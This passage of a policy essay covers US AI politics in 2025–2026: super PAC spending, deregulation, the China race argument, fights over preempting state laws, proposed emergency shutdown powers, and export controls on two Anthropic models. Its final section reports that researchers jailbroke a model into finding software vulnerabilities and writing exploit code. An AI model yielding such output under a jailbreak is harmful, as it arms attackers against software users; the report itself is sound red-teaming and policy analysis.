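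Leading the Future defeated its main target when Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the network did not replace a supporter of regulation with an opponent. Bores later told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

After the primaries, both networks became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) found that they had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, and that by late October only 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. The table shows the results of some of the main contests.

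| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8.16 million against Bores | $15.03 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | — | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th | $310,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | — | Flint conceded |
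| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | — | Buckhout lost in November |
| Colorado 8th | — | $599,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd | — | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Marques lost in November |

Graham's defeat was the most embarrassing for the industry. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, used the money against her and called her "Data Center Darline". Stan reported that voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures that night. But Democrats won control of Congress in the same election, so Graham and the other losing Republicans might have lost even without the AI donors' money. Republicans backed by Public First did poorly too. And voters who resent a data center's effect on electricity bills may not have a view on whether the Secretary of Commerce should be able to shut down a model.

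Win rates are also a poor measure of a network's influence, because a super PAC can raise its rate by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. White has described this as a deliberate strategy among cryptocurrency and AI groups. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, published the morning after the election, she wrote that the side those groups backed had lost nine of the 12 competitive races that, by her count, had a declared winner.

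### Did the industry block an emergency power?

Leading the Future clearly opposed strict regulation, especially by states. Its largest campaign was against Bores, who co-wrote a state law on safety plans and reporting. Evidence that the network campaigned against an emergency power is harder to find. When Bores lost his primary, nobody in the House had introduced the FRONTIER Act, and Ted Lieu didn't introduce the AI Kill Switch Act until a month later.

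The network does not seem to have spent money to defeat any of the four lead sponsors of those bills, two from each party. Bores was the only candidate its Democratic arm spent money to oppose, and White's tracker shows no spending against any Republican. These totals exclude Build American AI's issue ads, so the network may have opposed the bills in other ways.

Public First spent almost $1 million supporting Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican (Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026)). In November Maloy helped announce the SAFE AI Act. It is at least as likely that the group chose her because she already took AI risk seriously as that its money led her to back the bill, and spending records cannot show which is true.

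Some companies supported rules that stopped short of an emergency power. Anthropic came round to SB 1047 after Wiener had softened it, and the federal bill it drafted in 2026 would have required the government to convince a court before blocking a model. A company can sincerely want regulation and still not want an official to be able to switch off its main product overnight. In 2024, OpenAI's Kwon asked for federal rules in place of state ones. That was a reason to oppose Wiener's bill but, on its face, also a reason to support a federal one.

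Lobbying may have mattered more than elections, but the public records are not detailed enough to show it. Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024 and $26 million in 2025. Over the same period, OpenAI's spending rose from $1.76 million to about $3 million, and Anthropic's from $720,000 to about $3 million. Meta's total also includes lobbying on privacy, children's safety and other subjects. Companies have to disclose which bills they lobby on, but not how much they spend on each or which side they take. The totals for 2024 and 2025 cannot include lobbying on the two House bills, which did not yet exist.

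If the industry blocked an emergency power, it most plausibly did so through lawmakers' fear of its super PACs, which would leave almost no trace in these records. A committee chair who saw $8 million spent against Bores might quietly decide not to schedule a markup, even if no company spent money on the bill or mentioned it. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White similarly wrote that much of the cryptocurrency super PACs' leverage comes from lawmakers' fear of them. Such fear could have held back the AI Kill Switch Act, but no member of Congress has publicly given it as a reason.

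If fear of the industry's money was a major obstacle, that fear should have weakened after the November election. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million, about a fifth of what it launched with. That is still enough to fight another primary on the scale of Bores's.

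## The change of course on AI safety in 2024 and 2025, and the argument from the race with China

The Trump administration had already turned against most AI regulation when Leading the Future launched in August 2025, so the network's money cannot explain that decision. Republicans had promised the change in their 2024 platform, and the administration made it in its first six months. It argued mainly that the United States was racing China to build the best AI and must not slow down.

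### From Biden's executive order to the AI Action Plan

President Joe Biden signed a broad executive order on AI in October 2023 that required developers of powerful models with potentially dangerous uses to share safety test results with the government. The order relied on the Defense Production Act for that authority (Defense One, 2024). It gave the government a way to learn about a dangerous model, which an official with an emergency power would need. But it did not let any official shut down a model, and a president generally cannot create such a power over private companies without a statute.

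At a rally in Iowa that December, Trump promised to cancel the order and ban the use of AI to censor Americans, according to The Washington Times (2024). The Republican Party (2024) put the repeal in its platform the following July, in a section on innovation that also covered cryptocurrency and space. The party called the order dangerous because it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. The second complaint had little to do with catastrophic risk. Biden's order covered much more than safety testing, including the government's use of AI in benefit programs, so a Republican who disliked those parts had a reason to reject all of it.

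Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement that required officials to review every action agencies had taken under Biden's order (Fortune, 2025). Officials also had to suspend or revise any actions that conflicted with the new policy and write an action plan, according to the policy database AGORA's summary, *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

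In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). Vance argued that overregulation would deter innovators from taking risks, and that large companies asking for safety rules might want protection from competitors. He also complained about political bias, citing an image generator that had shown George Washington as black.

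The rest of the speech was milder than its best-known line. Vance said he did not mean that all safety concerns should "go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*). He also promised to keep adversaries from getting AI capabilities that threatened Americans.

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute, which tested models for the department, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that censorship and regulation had operated "under the guise of national security". CAISI's new tasks included resisting burdensome foreign rules, but it would also test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers under voluntary agreements with developers. FedScoop thought its main role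 was largely unchanged. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie took this continuity as a sign of bipartisan support. MacKenzie was writing for an advocacy group that later endorsed the AI Kill Switch Act.

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which begins by declaring a race for global dominance in AI. The first item under its first heading is removing red tape. In the full text, which the think tank CNAS (2025) published with commentary, the administration said AI was too important to "smother in bureaucracy" at such an early stage. The plan also called for research on controlling AI systems, testing of frontier models for national security risks, and a "mature" federal capacity to respond to AI incidents. But it did not ask Congress for the power to order a shutdown. Without that power, a federal response team could advise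 a developer during an incident but could not force it to shut down a system.

The administration objected more to the word "safety" than to the work done under that name. Trump, Vance and Lutnick all associated AI rules with censorship, which made "safety" hard for a Republican to defend. The term "national security" remained acceptable and covered many of the same dangers, though Lutnick's examples did not include loss of control. A Republican could still support an emergency power over a model that helped people build weapons, provided the bill's sponsors presented it as a security measure.

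### Sam Altman's testimony in 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, changed his public position over the same period. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, written for the May 2023 hearing on AI, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider licensing or registration for models above a "crucial threshold of capabilities". Altman went further in person, telling Senator Kennedy, who would propose the AI Emergency Button Act three years later, that he would create an agency that could grant licenses and take them away, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*.

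Lindsey Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, also favored licensing and wanted only certified AI programs to operate, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

On May 8, 2025, Altman testified at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the committee, asked how harmful it would be for the United States to copy the European Union and adopt a "heavy-handed prior approval" process. Altman said it would be "disastrous", according to the hearing record in Lima-Strong (2025), *Transcript*. He said that a leading model needs computing power, algorithms and data, that a country whose rules restricted any of them could fall behind, and that people would then use a better product from somewhere else. Brad Smith of Microsoft and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD agreed with him.

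Altman had clearly reversed himself on licensing, but Cruz's question made the reversal look larger than it was, because Cruz asked about government approval for AI in general and Altman's 2023 proposal covered only models above a threshold. In 2025 Altman still told Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, that risk-based rules made sense to him. He also objected specifically to approval before release, which an emergency power does not require, so a person could share his 2025 view and still support an emergency power.

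He may have changed his mind because of China, but by then a licensing delay would also have hurt OpenAI far more than in 2023. ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users, and the company was building a data center in Texas that he expected to be the largest AI training facility in the world. The committee's chairman was also openly hostile to regulation, so a request for it there was unlikely to succeed.

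### The argument from the race with China

Altman's answer to Cruz contained much of the case that opponents of AI regulation make from competition with China. In full, the argument has four premises:

1. The American lead over China is small.
2. Regulation slows the country that adopts it.
3. China will not slow down too.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the harm that the regulation prevents.

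The argument depends on all four. For example, a country could slow down without falling behind if it had a ten-year lead, or if its rival was slowing at the same rate.

There is good evidence that America's lead over China is small, although measurements of it vary widely. Altman told Cruz that American models were ahead by "not a huge amount of time". In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with public weights, and found it about eight months behind the frontier. The Decoder reported that Britain's government testing institute put the gap for open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. According to the State of AI Report, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models had effectively closed.

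Then in July the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. In one widely watched ranking of text models, it finished above the model that had been Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40 percent less. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that America's lead of six to twelve months might have collapsed. But The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at hacking. CAISI cautioned that its own estimate of the model's overall hacking ability came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

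By the autumn, measures of the gap between American and Chinese models conflicted. The state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at about 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a gap of up to nine months. The Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), reported that in early December the best American model scored 65 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model scored 47 and ranked twelfth.

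Some of that apparent change came about because Artificial Analysis had revised the index in late October. The new version has more software engineering, scientific research and unpublished test questions. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world on the old version. 祁 thought the harder tests were fairer because they come closer to the work people now want from AI. Even so, the largest of these estimates is less than a year, which opponents of regulation can reasonably call small.

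The premise that regulation slows the leader has weaker support. Cruz told the hearing that the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993, that the American one is now more than 50 percent larger, and that EU firms receive only 6 percent of global funding for AI start-ups. But he credited the American advantage to shale oil and gas as well as technology, and Europe also has less venture capital and a more divided market. It is hard to tell how much of the difference regulation caused.

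Light rules have not visibly slowed American developers. California's SB 53, a reporting law, has applied to the largest ones since January 2026. In December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all based in California, dominated the top ten of the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic had the best score, less than six months after the Commerce Department restricted two of its models. But nobody knows how well Anthropic would have done without the restrictions, and a licensing system could delay developers much more than SB 53 does.

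China's AI rules complicate the premise that it will not slow down. Since August 2023 the Chinese government has required a security assessment for public AI services that could influence opinion. Companies must also register their algorithms, and regulators can order a provider to suspend a service that seriously breaks the rules. China therefore had a form of prior approval while its developers were closing much of the gap with the United States, which is evidence against the claim that approval always puts a country behind.

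However, these rules are mostly about political control, and they exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China. So they are poor evidence that China would pause its most advanced research because of a danger to the world. No one knows whether China would follow an American slowdown or exploit it, because the United States has not yet slowed down enough to test this.

China's pace also depends partly on American models. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and The Decoder suggested that this might explain Kimi K3's uneven abilities. Ahmed listed export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese developers. If American developers slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy, and some would probably slow down too.

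The claim that losing the lead would be worse than the harm a rule would prevent is both a prediction and a value judgment. Smith argued that whichever country's technology spread first would be hard to displace, as Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, had shown with 5G networks. He pointed out that 78 percent of the world's people live outside both China and the United States. Vance warned in Paris that countries buying such technology from authoritarian governments were letting those governments into their information infrastructure. These are serious losses, but they have to be weighed against the specific danger a rule would address. If a rule prevents only a slight chance of minor harm, the lead is probably worth more, but the comparison is very different if a model is about to help someone kill thousands of people.

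### Does the argument apply to an emergency power?

An emergency power would do little to reduce the United States' lead until an official used it, and an order would then usually affect only one company. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order of 45 days followed by a final order of 90 could last 135 days, about four and a half months, before the Secretary of Commerce needed a new finding. By the British estimate, orders lasting that long could eliminate most or all of a developer's lead over the best open models.

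But the developer's American competitors would keep working. On the December index, OpenAI and Google each had a model that scored 62, three points behind Anthropic's and 15 ahead of the best Chinese model. If the government had taken the top model offline, the American lead would have fallen from 18 points to 15. The loss would be much larger if several companies' models had the same dangerous flaw and the government had to stop them all.

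A long order might also do more damage than its length suggests. 祁 thought that recursive self-improvement might be an important reason for the renewed American lead. If so, a developer that lost its best model for four months would also lose the research the model would have done, which would delay each later model. An order under the FRONTIER Act could have this effect because the act covers internal use. An official could avoid most of this damage by cutting off the public but not the company's researchers, unless the danger came from internal use.

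Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act argue that shutdown controls would help American companies compete. Mark Beall, who heads the AI Policy Network, compared such controls to brakes, without which nobody could safely drive a car at speed (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). He thought that developers able to monitor and stop their systems would release them faster and win customers with more at stake. CNAS (2025) had similarly argued in November 2025 that progress depended on managing AI's risks, partly because doing so would maintain public trust and prevent setbacks. If Congress responded to a disaster with a ban, it could delay the industry longer than a temporary order would.

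Beall's comparison doesn't fully fit an emergency power, because drivers operate their own brakes, while a government official would be able to order a shutdown. His argument works well for a duty to build shutdown controls, which Kennedy proposed, but the power to order their use needs a further reason. One possible reason is that customers would trust a model more if someone other than its developer could stop it, since the developer loses money during a shutdown. A hospital or a bank might well agree, but it might also worry that an official's mistake would cut off a service it depends on.

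Opponents can reply that any shutdown power would deter investment, even if the government never used it. A data center takes years to pay for itself, and an order could cut off much of its revenue without notice. Investors would have to account for the risk of such an order, including a mistaken or politically motivated one. Vance's warning about overregulation is similar, though he was not discussing emergency powers. This objection is stronger against the AI Kill Switch Act, whose orders have no expiry date, than against the FRONTIER Act.

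However, investors already face some of this risk, as the Commerce Department's restrictions on Anthropic's models showed. A statute with a defined trigger, a time limit and court review might make government action easier to predict. Aviation companies raise money even though the government can ground their aircraft. But regulators also certify each type of aircraft before it carries passengers, which gives aviation investors an assurance that AI investors lack.

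The race with China is therefore a weak reason to reject a short, narrow emergency power, and a better reason to limit how long orders last and how far they apply to research. The argument may still have had a real effect in Congress, because a member who hears that America must not slow down may not distinguish a license from a 45-day order.

### Where the partisan account fails

Some evidence fits the idea that Republicans blocked AI safety law after 2024. Cruz told the May 2025 hearing that "standards" was often a code word for regulation. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that he considered even light measures such as testing programs unnecessary at best. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, complained at the hearing that seven bills the committee had approved in 2024 had died in that year's lame-duck session, and she partly blamed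 Cruz. One was a bill on AI standards that she had written with Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill later stalled in the same committee.

But not all Republicans shared Cruz's position. John Thune of South Dakota, who became Senate majority leader in January 2025, had worked with Klobuchar on a bill to set safeguards for the riskiest civilian uses of AI. Mitt Romney and Hawley had each led a bill on frontier models, and Republicans cosponsored both House emergency-power bills in 2026.

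Opposition also came from outside Congress. In June 2025, 17 Republican governors objected to a proposed freeze on state AI laws, which the Senate then removed by 99 to 1. In October, Steve Bannon signed an open letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, and in December, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida proposed state limits on AI. These positions make it hard to describe AI regulation as something only Democrats wanted, but they don't amount to support for an emergency power. A governor can want to protect children from chatbots, or to protect the state's authority, without wanting a federal official to control frontier models.

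Democrats did not reliably support it either. California's Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047 after eight Democrats in Congress had asked him to. The legislature had passed the bill, although Cruz told the hearing that it had been "overwhelmingly defeated".

In the only poll that bears directly on shutdowns, the AI Policy Institute found that 86 percent of voters, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, wanted developers to have a guaranteed ability to shut down their systems. Lieu and Moran cited the result in their announcement but gave no separate figure for each party. The poll was also about what companies must be able to do, and someone who wants Anthropic to have an off switch may not want the Secretary of Homeland Security to control it. Congress has never held a recorded floor vote on an emergency power over AI, so its voting record does not show how the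 parties divide.

The administration's conduct in 2026 is hardest to explain with the partisan account. Its officials began to take AI's security risks seriously after Mythos, and in June the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic. CAISI kept testing models under its new name. Yet Trump opposed regulation in September. These positions are easier to reconcile if the administration objected mainly to binding rules and was willing to intervene in particular cases. A president who thinks he can already use an old law to stop a model has less reason to want a new law, especially one that adds conditions, deadlines and court review.

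## The fight over overriding state AI laws

Starting in May 2025, Republican leaders repeatedly tried to pass a law that would stop the states from regulating AI. They failed twice in 2025, without publicly offering any federal safety rules in exchange. In 2026 some of them began to offer such rules, which is how one bill came to include both a federal emergency power and a provision overriding state AI laws.

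### The ten-year freeze in the 2025 budget bill

In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending package. The moratorium would have barred states and cities from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy, as well as generally applicable laws, such as a fraud statute that covers a chatbot and a human salesman alike. As Bullock put it, the moratorium would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing".

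Republicans put the moratorium on state AI laws in the budget package because the Senate can pass a budget bill through reconciliation, which requires a simple majority instead of 60 votes. The package was so large that some members overlooked the moratorium. After the House passed the package 215 to 214, Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, said she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

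Every provision in a reconciliation bill has to affect federal spending or revenue, so Ted Cruz rewrote the freeze as a condition on federal broadband money. A state that enforced its own AI laws could lose funds. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with him that exempted some laws on child safety and the use of people's likenesses. She abandoned the deal about a day later, saying that Congress should pass federal protections such as the Kids Online Safety Act before it blocked the states' own. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to adopt an amendment by Blackburn and Maria Cantwell that removed the freeze.

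That margin overstates the opposition. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the freeze was going to lose, and Cruz voted to remove it. Blackburn had also told the freeze's supporters what she wanted in return for backing it, and a year later the White House offered her almost exactly that.

### The defense bill and Trump's executive order

The next attempt used the annual defense bill, a sensible choice because most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 had gone through it (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). By November 17, 2025, House Republican leaders were considering using the bill to preempt state AI laws, and Trump endorsed the idea the next day, writing that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*).

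Cruz and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise of Louisiana privately circulated language for the provision. A coalition of technology companies lobbied for it with support from David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser. The leaders never published the text, so nobody outside the talks could tell which state laws would survive. Adams (2025), writing in the conservative Daily Signal, warned that the provision might void many state laws protecting children.

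On December 2, Scalise said the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Democrats and several Republican lawmakers and governors had fiercely opposed the idea, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025). The final bill left preemption out.

Trump then acted without Congress by signing an executive order on December 11. It directed the attorney general to form a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the money in a federal broadband program, and it directed White House advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

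An executive order binds federal officials but cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this objection within days. The order could still pressure states. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and both Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026 the state replaced the law with a milder one before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that a law like Colorado's is invalid where it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

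These measures gave AI companies some of what they wanted without any concession to supporters of regulation. But a court could reject the government's legal arguments, and a later president could cancel the order, so the companies still had good reason to want a statute.

In recommendations published on March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". An ordinary bill to create one would need 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore some Democratic support. Jung (2026), of the think tank TechFreedom, argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that Congress cannot override state AI laws without compromise, but that compromise alone would not be enough.

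### The bargain in the Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and then spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. Lori Trahan eventually agreed, and wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had persuaded her. On June 4, 2026, they and two more members from each party released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a 269-page discussion draft, a text that members circulate for comment before introducing a bill.

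Obernolte would get a three-year freeze on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, and Trahan would get federal oversight of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those developers would have to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to outside audits. The audits would take place twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Violations of the safety requirements could cost up to $1 million a day.

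CAISI would license the auditors and write rules on their conflicts of interest, and its budget would rise from $15 million a year to $100 million, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). State attorneys general could enforce the federal standards.

Bullock thought Trahan had gained more than a little, even though California, New York and Illinois already had laws on frontier safety. Under Illinois's law a developer pays its own auditor, and Bullock expected auditors to compete to be the least troublesome. California's SB 53 sets no quality standard for safety plans, and xAI complied with a cursory one. The federal draft would have let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for both audits and plans, which a state agency would struggle to do for companies based elsewhere.

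The bargain's drawbacks depended on how much state law it would override, and readers of the draft disagreed even about its main targets. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three frontier safety laws. Roll Call noted that the draft did not distinguish federalizing these laws from preempting them. But the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Illinois's law and others like it would survive.

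The draft defined development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including choosing training goals, training, fine-tuning and deciding whether the model is safe to release. It exempted laws about how people use or deploy AI. Bullock doubted that courts would separate development and use so cleanly. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. A court that applied the same reasoning to AI would look at a state law's practical effect, so the freeze might also cover a rule for chatbots if a developer could obey it only by training the model differently.

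Bullock thought the freeze would almost certainly cover Colorado's new law and a Texas law against developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. He was less sure about state laws on chatbots that talk to children. He worried more about laws states had not yet written, because a freeze starting in late 2026 would last through most of 2029, when models would probably be more dangerous.

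The freeze might also have affected state shutdown rules. It would probably have voided a requirement like the one in SB 1047, that developers build a shutdown mechanism before training a model, because that regulates development. A state law letting an official stop a model already in use would have had a better chance of surviving, because it concerns deployment.

### Who accepted the bargain and who refused it

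Few members of Congress other than the draft's six sponsors publicly supported it. One sponsor, Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said that Congress had a responsibility to set clear rules that encourage innovation. The draft included several bipartisan bills, on subjects from cybersecurity to data centers, which gave more members a stake in it.

The House Democrats' commission on AI, led by Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, opposed the draft the same day, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not be a basis for productive talks. Lieu later said the commission spoke only for itself. He agreed with Trahan that regulation was urgent, but thought she should have won over more groups and members first. He also said the commission would have its own plan by the end of the year, for when Democrats controlled the House, according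 to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

That timetable suggests Democrats had a reason to refuse that had little to do with the draft's wording. Those who expected their party to win the House in November, which it did, could hope to write a bill in January that gave up less.

The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the preemption clause. So did Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group, which had begun running advertisements in Massachusetts against Trahan's position before the draft came out. The group's president, Brad Carson, said the bill would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling that no state could exceed.

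Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but did not think it justified preemption. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said the draft traded away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return".

Republican leaders did not support the draft either. Scalise favored preemption, but said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee and its chairman, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, for AI legislation. That committee had written the ten-year moratorium, and it later received the FRONTIER Act. Scalise had little reason to accept the concessions in Obernolte's draft if he thought Guthrie might get preemption with fewer.

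AI companies had similar reasons for caution. The draft would have frozen fewer state laws than the 2025 moratorium, for less than a third as long, and it required audits in exchange. Bullock joked that everyone hated the draft. He thought it contained the best federal plan for frontier safety so far, but that the preemption clause would make it harmful on balance.

### Other trades and the 2027 defense bill

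Within a week of the draft's release, news emerged that the White House was negotiating with senators over a different three-year freeze, paired with measures unrelated to frontier models. These were the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill against unauthorized digital replicas of people, and age verification, according to Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*. Blackburn, who had defeated the 2025 freeze, was leading the drafting. Free speech groups objected to the package.

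In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft much closer to an emergency power. It would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which cites a Reuters story. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate that month but saw no quick route to a law.

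The defense bill for fiscal 2027 gave supporters of preemption another chance. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Senators had tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but there was no public sign of preemption text. Broadband Breakfast's November 29 list of the past year's main attempts to override state laws included the executive order, the March recommendations and the trade commission's proposal, but not the defense bill. Negotiators can still add a provision late in the year, as Scalise hoped to do in 2025.

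| Attempt | Length of freeze | Offered in return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, May to July 2025 | 10 years, then 5 in a compromise | No federal AI safety rules | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Defense bill, late 2025 | No public text | No public text | Leaders dropped it |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | 3 years | Audits, safety plans and incident reports | Sponsors moved the frontier safety part to the FRONTIER Act |
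| White House talks with Blackburn, June 2026 | 3 years | Online safety bills | No law by December 2026 |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | — | Duty of care and a power to block unsafe models | No law by December 2026 |

### Did preemption hold back an emergency power?

Preemption failed to pass by itself in 2025, so its supporters probably needed something to trade, and a Democrat like Trahan wanted safety rules. The June draft apparently contained no emergency power. None of the provisions on catastrophic risk that Bullock described would have let an official order a shutdown, and he complained that a developer might not have to do anything about an auditor's bad findings. In July, Obernolte and Trahan added emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act and kept a limit on state laws. The Senate draft in September also combined emergency orders with a limit on state laws. Members who wanted either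 bill's power to stop a model would therefore have had to vote for preemption too.

Steinhauser liked much of the June draft but opposed it anyway, which is good evidence that broad preemption reduced support for the bills. Bullock predicted that most AI safety advocates would support the draft, or at least stop fighting it, if it clearly replaced only the three state frontier laws. However, both were judging audits and safety plans, and neither has a vote in Congress. The Democratic commission also thought the draft was too weak, so narrower preemption might not have satisfied its members.

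The AI Kill Switch Act had no general preemption clause, and it also stalled. This suggests that removing the clause from the FRONTIER Act probably would not have been enough to pass it. However, this is only one comparison, the bills differed in many other ways, and both were introduced little more than three months before an election.

The opposite reading is that preemption gave an emergency power its best chance of passing. On this view, the AI Kill Switch Act stalled because it offered nothing to supporters of preemption, who included the president, the House majority leader, the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee and an industry network with tens of millions of dollars. No comparably powerful group was lobbying for a shutdown power. Obernolte's record supports this reading, because he backed a freeze on state AI laws with no safety rules in 2025 but accepted audits in 2026, when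 he needed a Democrat's support. The FRONTIER Act also became the leading House bill, by Broadband Breakfast's account, even though two fairly junior members wrote it.

But the supporters of preemption had not won a statute by December 2026, even with the president's support, so it is doubtful that they could have passed an emergency power as well. Congress can also pass AI provisions without preempting state AI laws, as it did in 2025 with the TAKE IT DOWN Act and later with a whole title on AI and other emerging technologies in the defense bill enacted that December. Neither law gave an official the power to shut down the largest developers' main product, though, so they do not show that Congress could pass an emergency power over the industry's opposition.

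Preemption probably helped a safety bill get Republican sponsors and attention, then lost it votes from Democrats who might have supported the rest of the bill. How many votes it lost is uncertain, because the leaders of both parties had other reasons to wait.

In November 2026 Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. This would answer Carson's objection and should be easier to pass in a Democratic House. But it would give the industry much less, since developers would have to follow any stricter California rules as well as the federal ones. Republicans who accepted safety rules in exchange for a single national standard would then have little reason to support them, and Trump, who had demanded such a standard, could still veto the bill.

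## The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models

Eight days after Obernolte and Trahan released their draft in June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, without any new law. It told the company to get an export license before letting any foreign person use them. Anthropic withdrew both models from all its customers, including Americans, and most customers could not use Fable again until July 1.

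### The order of June 12 and how it ended

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The government feared that people could get similar help from Fable 5 by jailbreaking it, or using prompts that get around its safeguards.

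Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way to jailbreak Fable. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that he described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon".

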